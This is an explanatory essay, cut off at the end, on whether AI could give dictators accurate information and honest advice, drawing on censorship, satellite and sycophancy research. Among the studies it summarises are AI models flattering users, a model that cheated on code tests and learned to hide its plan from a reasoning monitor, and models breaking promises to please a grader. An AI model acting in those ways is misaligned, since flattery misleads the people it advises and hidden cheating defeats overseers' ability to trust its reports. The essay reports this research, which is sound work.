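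Maduro lost power on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured him and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Regime Mechanics points out that a decade of hyperinflation and sanctions had not removed him. His misrule may have made him an easier target by leaving him friendless and weak, since a popular president with a functioning army would have been harder to seize. But very few dictators are within easy reach of a hostile superpower, and fewer still face one willing to send troops into their capital. The United States had wanted Maduro gone for years before it acted.

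Maduro's regime survived his capture. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took office within days. By July she had appointed more than 50 ministers, deputy ministers and other officials, according to Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026), which describes her government as operating under tutelage. TIME's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026) similarly calls her a Trump proxy. Her 180-day interim mandate was due to expire on 3 July with nothing settled about what would follow, according to MercoPress's *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). Two earthquakes had killed more than 2,500 people nine days earlier.

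Rodríguez was still in power in November, when she told *The New Yorker* that she had never wanted to take part in elections (Runrun.es, *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones»*, 2026). By then Venezuelans had lived through an economic collapse, a stolen election and a foreign army's capture of their president, and they were still waiting to choose a government.

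## Whether AI can tell a ruler what people hide

Maduro knew that Venezuela's economy had collapsed, but Mao planned the 1959 grain quotas with harvest figures nearly twice the true ones, and better figures might have saved many lives. If AI could supply such figures, that would cast doubt on the fourth premise of the self-destruction argument, which holds that nothing a ruler can acquire would remove the errors while leaving the ruler's power intact.

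How much AI can help depends on where its data come from. Wintrobe's dilemma applies in full to social media posts, survey answers and the reports that officials send to the capital, because a frightened person can always lie or keep quiet. Satellite images of fields, electricity meter readings and bank payment records do not depend on people's candour.

### The case for central control

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could turn a weakness of dictatorship into a strength. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads the work among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship brings all the information to one place. In the twentieth century, nobody there could process it fast enough to decide well, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American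 one.

Machine learning programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, and they work better with more examples. A government with the records of a billion people in one database should therefore get better programs than one that protects privacy and has partial records on a million.

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) notes that East Germany's secret police had more data than its analysts could process. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that Romania's Securitate had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not keep track of everyone. He expects that a future Ceaușescu could do it with phones, cameras and AI.

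This is a good argument about reports that nobody had time to read. The grain reports of 1958 reached Beijing promptly and leaders there read them, but the reports were false.

### Learning from people who keep quiet

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how well AI works when it learns from people who are afraid to speak. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful information its data contain and the worse its AI performs. He called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*

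Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. To approximate the tools that real censors use, he used a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further in political crises, when people write what they had been holding back. Training the AI on more of the same data hardly helped.

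Collecting more data would not show an AI program what people are afraid to write. Suppose 10,000 people post about food prices and 1,000 of them are angry. In a free country, the program would have about 1,000 angry posts to learn from. If 98% of the angry people hold back, it has 20, all of them cautious. Ten times as many posts would add more cautious complaints but no open call to march on the town hall, because nobody has dared to write one. When a crisis comes and people do write such calls, the program has no earlier examples to compare them with.

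Yang measured how well a program censors, not how well it informs a ruler, which is probably harder. A censor only has to recognise dangerous posts that people have written, while a ruler also wants to know about people who post nothing. A better program could interpret the 20 angry posts more accurately, but, like the ruler with six bad reports out of 100, it could not tell from them how many people were keeping quiet.

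Accuracy improved considerably when Yang added posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control. These posts gave the program examples of what people in China were afraid to write. This only partly solves the problem, because uncensored conversation abroad differs from the conversation people in China would have if they could speak freely. It also requires a free country somewhere. A reader of Farrell's article compared this to an old joke in which communism takes over the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. The totalitarian world government that Caplan fears would have no free country to learn from.

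Another reader objected that the Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local reports and informers. That is a fair objection to the idea that poor data will bring the Party down, but the famine is strong evidence that the Party did not govern well with poor data.

### A ruler's assumptions in the data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace answered Harari in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), before Yang's results were widely known. They argued that machine learning can give rulers false confidence by presenting their own assumptions as findings. The ruler's ideology influences what the program is designed to find, its goals and how officials interpret the results. People who suffer from a biased program in a democracy can protest, sue or vote against the government, but in a dictatorship they mostly cannot, and the officials who run the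 program may share its bias.

Suppose dissent is equally common in two districts, but the police distrust the first and send it 60 of their 100 patrols. Arrests follow the patrols, so about 60% of them happen there. A program that learns from the arrest records will recommend sending 60 patrols to that district next year. The new arrests will seem to confirm the advice, so the original mistake can last indefinitely even if no one lies.

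Officials can also change the conditions being measured so that the figures look better. Xi Jinping said that data and AI had helped his campaign against rural poverty, but he later acknowledged flaws in the campaign. Farrell and colleagues report that officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty figures, and that some of the villagers later became poor again.

Automated censorship can remove useful information too. Human reviewers once did most of the deleting on Chinese platforms, but by 2023 China had over a billion internet users, who wrote too much for people to check by hand (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A program that deletes posts within seconds may also remove the complaints about government performance that Chinese censors have tended to allow, before leaders can read them.

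Language models have weakened part of this argument since 2022. The programs that Farrell and colleagues described did narrow tasks, for which somebody had to choose the categories and the measure of success in advance. A current language model can read a million petitions and list the most common complaints, including ones no official thought to count. It can compare a governor's harvest report with rail freight records and point out discrepancies. Developers also train such models on text from many countries, so the models have already learned from some of the uncensored writing that improved Yang's program, though they still cannot recover what people never wrote down.

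Language models have also brought a new problem, which Yang describes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. Text from free countries helps dictatorships to censor, while censored text and propaganda influence the AI that democracies build. Amed and Knockel (2025), who designed a program to detect censorship, warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

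*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. The researchers first searched an open collection of web pages that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions.

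The researchers then trained an existing model further on government-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. After the same amount of extra training on ordinary Chinese web text, the model still answered that China is autocratic, so the change did not come simply from more training in Chinese.

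Commercial models showed the same tendency. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects they chose it about half the time, as chance would predict. In a comparison of 37 countries, those with a less free press tended to get more favourable answers about their governments in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with newer models, and the main patterns remained.

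Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with the state's articles removed, so part of the difference between languages could have other causes, such as what ordinary people write about their governments. The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether models get facts wrong about grain stocks or tank numbers. But a ruler who asks in his own language whether the people support him may get an answer drawn from his own state's newspapers, even from a model with no tendency to flatter its user.

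The ruler could ask in English or use a foreign model, but the answers might still be censored. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models and found that American ones sometimes applied the political restrictions of authoritarian countries to users elsewhere. Chinese law requires models offered in China to censor, which can affect harmless questions. The Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had deleted a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because it touched on Mao. A ruler could order a version without these rules, but it would still have been trained on much of the same text.

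### Night lights and harvests

Satellite measurements don't depend on people being candid. Towns usually get brighter at night as they get richer, so countries whose lights brighten by the same amount should report similar growth. Luis Martínez compared reported growth with night lights in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a country that reports 5% growth has really grown by about 3.7%.

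This estimate describes autocracies in general, so a ruler cannot use it to identify which governor is lying. A ruler could compare each province's lights with its reported growth and send inspectors where the two disagree. This check would work least well in the countryside, because a good harvest does not produce more light.

Crops need a different method, which relies on the fact that healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect infrared. Satellites that measure both can follow how a crop is growing. The first Landsat satellite, which the United States launched in 1972, could do this. In 1977, American agencies used Landsat images and weather records to forecast a poor Soviet wheat harvest months before the Soviet government published its figures.

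Satellite estimates would probably have exposed the most exaggerated reports of 1958. If such estimates were usually within 20% of the truth, one for Shandong's harvest of about 12 million tonnes would probably have been between roughly 10 and 14 million, while the province reported 50 million. Jilin's exaggeration of 13% could have escaped notice. The national harvest was about 200 million tonnes, so even an estimate 20% too high would have been 240 million, far below the 375 million that Tan Zhenlin gave Mao as the worst case.

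The 15% fall in 1959 would have been harder to see in any one province than in the national total, because errors partly cancel when many estimates are added together. If the estimates for 22 provinces of equal size had unrelated errors of 20%, the typical error in the total would be 20/√22, or about 4%, small enough for the fall to stand out. The errors would not cancel if the same cloudy summer skewed the estimates everywhere.

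A photograph of a field cannot show how much grain reaches a kitchen. In the autumn of 1958, part of China's crop rotted because the people who should have harvested it were making steel, so an estimate based on September photographs would have been too high. Satellites also could not have measured how much the state's collectors took from each village. Accurate figures might still have led Beijing to set lower quotas and export less grain in early 1959. They would have mattered less after the Lushan meeting that July, because Mao already knew that the Great Leap Forward was starving people.

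### A thousand plotters among ten million people

Rulers also want AI to identify their enemies, but errors are a much bigger problem there. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a "calibration dilemma". A program that rates how dangerous people are needs a cut-off above which the police act. Lowering the cut-off catches more plotters but also more innocent people, and raising it has the opposite effect.

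Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are plotting against the ruler, and a test errs 1% of the time each way. It correctly flags 990 plotters. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, or about 100,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is a plotter. The police could change the cut-off or test the suspects again:

| What the police do | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
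|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone once | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Raise the cut-off until only 1 innocent person in 10,000 is flagged, at the cost of missing half the plotters | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Keep the low cut-off, then give everyone flagged a second, independent test | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Add a third independent test | 970 | 30 | 10 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That seems too strong, since three independent tests would nearly solve the problem, but real tests are seldom independent. A courier may look suspicious both on camera and in phone records simply because the job involves passing the interior ministry every day and often calling strangers. Plotters also adapt by leaving their phones at home or talking in code, and the test then misses far more than 1% of them.

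False alarms can be serious for the people involved. Harari recounts that in 2017 Israeli security forces arrested a Palestinian labourer after Facebook's translation program mistranslated his "Good morning" as "Hurt them". They released him once they realised the mistake.

It is less clear how much false alarms matter to a ruler. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate a great many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian counter with China's pandemic health codes, which marked each person green, yellow or red on a phone and could confine people to their homes. Anger at wrong codes and long lockdowns contributed to the protests of November 2022, and Beijing lifted most of the restrictions in December. Pan thinks people protested because the lockdowns disrupted daily life for much of the population. If she is right, a ruler could wrongly arrest one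 person in a hundred without provoking a similar reaction.

The calibration dilemma matters less for policy disasters, because hunger is common in a famine. If 60 of 100 provinces have empty granaries, a sensor that errs 1% of the time in each direction would flag about 60 provinces, and more than 99% of those warnings would be true. AI may therefore be better at finding famines than conspiracies, even though rulers usually have a stronger motive to look for conspiracies.

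### Officials who control the machines

Even when sensors collect the information, the people who install them and handle the results have careers to protect. Truex puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 400 million, and Weber puts it at 700 million. Weber writes that Beijing's leaders want to watch events directly, so that local officials can no longer play down a riot or exaggerate a success. The capital and neighbouring Hebei province already share a system, while information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

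Watching people does not always reveal what they will do next. In 2024, students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometres to Kaifeng at night for fun. The authorities followed the rides for weeks with drones and cameras, but were still surprised when tens of thousands of cyclists blocked the highway. The police abruptly stopped the rides in November. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that two years earlier, the movement against lockdowns had grown for months under heavy online censorship and surveillance.

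Local officials can also keep a warning system from working. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online network for reporting infectious diseases directly. Farrell and colleagues write that when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the network. They punished the doctor Li Wenliang for warning others, and they kept announcing no new cases until important local political meetings had ended.

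Officials can also use such a system for their own ends. In 2022, bank customers in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings tried to travel to a protest, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the codes would have seen a disease outbreak instead of a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress warnings when leaders demand stability and to invent threats when leaders demand vigilance. They add that the companies selling these systems have reasons to exaggerate the systems' reliability.

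The clearest case of officials rejecting a system that exposed them is an older one, an anti-corruption program called Zero Trust. It compared government databases to find signs of corruption such as unexplained property or suspicious transfers. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it had helped to catch more than 8,700 officials, but that only about 30 counties and cities had tried it and some of them had switched it off. Xi could presumably have ordered them to switch it back on, but a ruler who exposes every corrupt official also threatens many of the people who keep him in power.

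Knowing more has another drawback for a ruler. Weber notes that China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints direct anger away from the central government. If citizens believe leaders in Beijing can see everything, they may ask why nobody there has answered their complaints. After the famine, Mao's government blamed bad weather and corrupt local leaders, an excuse that would have been much harder to believe if he could have seen every granary.

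## Whether AI advisers correct or flatter

Mao persisted with the Great Leap Forward after he knew it was starving people, so better figures alone might not have stopped him. Satellite pictures only give a ruler information, which he can ignore. A language model can also explain why a plan will fail, answer his objections and repeat the warning the next day. But it can instead tell him that the plan is brilliant. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an adviser, human or AI, to say what the listener wants to hear.

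### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then refine it with ratings. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices and score each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

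Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, the chance of each possible answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward score, and β measures how hard the developers push the model toward high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a ruler's false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the ruler. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β). The model then agrees about 40% of the time if β is 2 and about 65% if β is 4. If the answers that correct the ruler scored higher, the same training would make the model correct the ruler more often.

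Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When a model drafted several replies and kept the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. So training on approval favoured the truth on most questions. But these were quiz questions with known answers, and a rater would find it much harder to judge an answer about whether a neighbouring country will fight.

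Researchers at Meta doubt that human raters are the main cause of flattery by AI. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where the user was right.

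The researchers also tested AI judges, which many developers use in place of human raters. They asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After training on 20 such sets of rules, a small model wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. But if a dictatorship builds its own model, its officials will write the grading rules and may well reward respect for the leader.

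Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that sycophancy is worst when the person asking the question also rates the answer, because people reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. If they are right, a ruler who personally rated an AI adviser would train it to share his misconceptions, much as Nero taught the Greek cities what to applaud.

### A listener who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested whether good reasoning protects people from flatterers, as a clever ruler might expect. They simulated users who draw exactly the right conclusions from what they believe.

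Each user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a neighbour's army is weak, and starts out thinking both answers equally likely. In every round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and replies with one claim. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer and otherwise points to the wrong one. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary.

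A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, after each report, so going from 50% to 99% sure takes 12 more reports for one answer than for the other. Chandra and colleagues counted users as deluded if they became 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

Users almost never became deluded when the chatbot was impartial. Delusion was significantly more common when the chatbot flattered them in just 10% of its replies, and half of them became deluded when it flattered them in every reply. A chatbot that always flattered gave users no information about the truth, so the conversation only strengthened whichever opinion they stated first.

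Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose the neighbour's army is strong, and the ruler says that it is weak. Only 40% of the facts suggest weakness, but the chatbot has two to choose from, and the chance that at least one of them suggests weakness is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Most of what the ruler hears will therefore be true but support his mistake. If he says that the army is strong, the chatbot will support that 84% of the time. With these numbers, he is equally likely to hear a fact for either view when he is about 71% sure that the army is weak. The conversation tends to lead him back to the truth if he is less sure than that, and to make him more certain of his mistake if he is more sure.

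Warning users also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and who estimated how often it did so. These users were deluded less often at every level of sycophancy, and they easily detected heavy flattery. But a chatbot that flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies still deluded significantly more of them than an impartial one. They found truthful flattery harder to detect than flattery that relied on invented claims.

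This model assumes the user has no other source of information. A user who could visit the border and count the tanks would not stay deluded for long. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to yes-men and may explain why very powerful people can seem detached from reality. That seems plausible for personalist rulers, since their other sources are often frightened officials who choose which facts to report in the same way.

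### Experiments with real people

Two groups of researchers have tested flattery on people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, recruited 557 people online and showed them the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers, which was simply that all three were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its examples:

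| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess, and it did not need to state anything false. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" and then saw 8, 10 and 12 had seen a genuine example of the rule but learned nothing from it. A general who asks for signs that the enemy is weak could similarly collect a long list of true ones.

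The large gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is the most reliable result. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples in how often people found the rule could be due to chance, but the difference in how confident people were could not. About 16% of the people who saw random examples left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones, which may have affected the confidence comparison. The whole task took most people about five minutes, and nothing depended on the answer.

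The second group, at Stanford, studied personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and 0.49 points lower on willingness to make amends. The differences were larger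 in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points and 1 to 1.5 points respectively. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the senior researcher, Dan Jurafsky, said people know chatbots flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic." Participants rated the flattering and the critical chatbot as equally objective. The more objective they thought their adviser was, the more its flattery affected them. People who knew an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

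These experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. According to the 2025 preprint of the Stanford paper, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The experiments therefore compared constant approval with constant disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

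### How current models score

The 51% figure describes models from 2024 and 2025, and models vary widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and gave them to 14 models, the newest from early 2026. The rate at which models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting ranged from 0.18% to almost 48%, so a ruler who wanted a candid adviser could already find one far better than the rest.

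The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average when a message signalled that the user did not welcome disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by the same amount for high-stakes questions as for medium-stakes ones.

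Dictators would probably do badly on both counts. They seldom sound open to disagreement, and a model trained on a ruler's speeches may not need a profile of that ruler. But nobody has run this test with a real head of state as the user.

Developers have reduced sycophancy in some newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. For a ruler, these replies are like false alarms, because an adviser that objects to every plan gives no useful warning of a disastrous one.

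Instructions to be candid can have a similar drawback. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no factual questions in Chinese. Telling the models not to flatter could reduce their agreement with false beliefs, but it could also make them unsure of answers they had got right before. Letting them reason before answering did not reliably help.

The documents given to a model also affect whether it corrects or flatters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that when a claim from a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, models more often side with the source. An AI adviser that has read a survey of the enemy's tank numbers is therefore more likely to contradict an overconfident ruler than one that has only the ruler's word. This gives power to whoever decides which documents the adviser reads.

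### Punished messengers

A good adviser also has to report bad news about its own work. Many Chinese officials in 1959 could not admit a grain shortage because they had reported record harvests the year before. AI models can also fail to mention their own shortcuts.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described one such case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model they were training on programming tasks learned to cheat on the tests of its code. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, the notes it produces while working toward an answer. When the researchers trained it hard against writing these plans, it still cheated often but learned to hide its intention. Anyone who judged the model by its notes would have thought its conduct had improved. A ruler who dismisses officials for reporting bad news makes the same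 mistake, because the reports can improve while the problems remain.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whom a model tries to please. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later stages of a training run that included no safety training. During a run like this, an automated grader scores the model's work. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

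They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The later version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's honesty depended more on what it had learned about the grader. These were unreleased versions of the model, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used.

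The model that learned to please its grader resembles the officials who reported miraculous harvests because Beijing rewarded them. They differ in several ways, most of which favour the AI. An official risks prison or death every time he brings bad news. A finished model faces no such punishment, and its habits come from training that has already ended, so a ruler's anger does not make next year's answers less honest unless someone uses his reactions to train it further. If training does go wrong, developers can retrain from a saved copy, whereas Mao could not restore his officials to the way they were before the purge of 1957.

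An AI adviser is also easier to test than a human one. A ruler can ask it the same question in many different ways, hide who is asking, or slip a known disaster into the reports to see whether the adviser mentions it. These tests may become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell an evaluation from real use, although so far this has had only a modest effect on its behaviour.

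AI advisers are worse than human officials in one way, because copies of the same model share the same habits. Even when most officials hide bad news, a few honest reports still reach the ruler, because some officials are braver or have less to lose. But if a model tends to leave out a certain kind of bad news, a hundred copies of it may all leave it out.

### Evidence that AI can correct people

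The technology that flatters people can also talk them out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The participants explained the theory and why they believed it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A comparison group who talked to the AI about something else changed their minds very little.

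This is good evidence that an AI can persuade people with firm beliefs. Conspiracy theorists are hard to persuade, and the model succeeded by answering each person's own arguments with specific facts. But it argued with them because the researchers had told it to. A ruler who wanted an AI to challenge him in the same way would have to tell it to, and most of the participants had much less invested in their theory than a ruler has in a war plan.

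AI could also correct a ruler by forecasting, and events show whether the forecaster was right. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a war ends in defeat, an adviser who gave a 90% chance of victory scores 0.81, and one who gave a 30% chance scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

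The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which scores models' and people's forecasts on conflicts, economics and other subjects. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, averaged 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute estimated from the trend that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. If so, a ruler will be able to get advice on foreign affairs about as good as that of the best human forecasters.

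ForecastBench measures how accurately a model forecasts when the question doesn't hint at a preferred answer. It doesn't test whether the model would give the same forecast to a dictator who has already announced that the war will be short, as rulers often do. Comparing an adviser's forecasts with what happened would expose one that flattered the ruler on many small questions. It would be less useful for wars, because few rulers start enough of them to distinguish bad advice from bad luck. If a ruler heeds a warning and doesn't go to war, he also never finds out whether the warning was right.

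Models have done less well in simulated crises. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) asked models for recommendations in 400 scenarios. The models differed widely in how readily they recommended escalation, and often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China.

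Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned about their opponents in sophisticated ways and sometimes deceived them, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure. In January 1991, the advice Saddam Hussein most needed was to withdraw from Kuwait. But the models were playing leaders and may behave differently as advisers. If they were equally unwilling to recommend withdrawal, an aggressive ruler could hear what he wanted even from a model that was not flattering him.

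### Which adviser a ruler would choose

The Stanford participants preferred the adviser that made their judgement worse. Across the experiments, they rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and they said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering adviser with similar questions. A ruler who chose between two AI advisers on the same basis would pick the flattering one.

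Rulers have stronger reasons than these participants to want the truth, because they can lose a war or be killed if they make a mistake. Some have acted on those reasons. Stalin gave able generals more freedom once Germany had invaded, and Franco accepted economists whose plan he disliked when Spain was running out of foreign currency. In both cases, bad advice had already done visible damage. Saddam dismissed his chief of staff for warning him about Kuwait when Iraq could still have withdrawn. On this evidence, rulers are most likely to choose a candid adviser after a disaster, which may help them avoid another.

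A ruler who wants candour would get it more easily from an AI than from a court. He could take advice in private, without anyone seeing him lose an argument, and he would not have to fear that the AI was plotting with a rival, as an able minister might. He would get a more candid answer if he asked "Who would win?" without first announcing that victory is certain, since models flatter less when users have not signalled that they dislike disagreement. The Stanford researchers found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

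The ruler's staff may be a bigger obstacle to honest advice. Most rulers would have officials choose the model, write its instructions and summarise its answers. An official who reports that the AI calls the ruler's favourite plan a mistake may take the blame, so it is safer to pick a flattering model or leave out the worst criticism.

It is hard to say whether flattery would affect a head of state more or less than it affected the people in these experiments. They were American adults recruited online, with an average age of about 38 in the Stanford studies, and were paid a few dollars to discuss a quarrel or a number puzzle. A dictator has intelligence agencies and long experience of flatterers, and may discount praise out of habit. But distrusting the adviser did not protect the Stanford participants. After the experiment, they also went back to friends and relatives who could tell them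 they were wrong, and a personalist ruler may have nobody left who dares to.

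## What an adviser both able and loyal would change

The fourth premise of the self-destruction argument is that nothing a ruler can acquire would remove his errors and leave his power intact. Today's AI models are a poor test of this premise, because some of them flatter and officials control what the models read. A clearer test is to ask which errors a ruler would still make if his adviser knew as much as the best expert, never flattered him, and had nothing to gain from his fall.

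### The model without betrayal

In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers avoid the ablest advisers because a rival's reward, R, can tempt an able adviser to hide a danger. Now take the reward away. An adviser who hides a danger earns nothing if the ruler falls and suffers a punishment if he survives, while an honest adviser collects a wage. Lying never pays, however able the adviser is. The ruler's chance of falling used to include both treachery and honest mistakes, and now only the mistakes are left:

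p = q(1 − θ)

As before, q is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable and θ is the adviser's competence. The ruler pays for the safe policy with probability qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ), because the adviser passes on every warning, including the false ones. With q at 0.3, as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Adviser's competence (θ) | Chance of falling if a rival can bribe the adviser | Chance of falling if nobody can | Chance of paying for the safe policy if nobody can |
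|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 18.2% | 0% | 30% |
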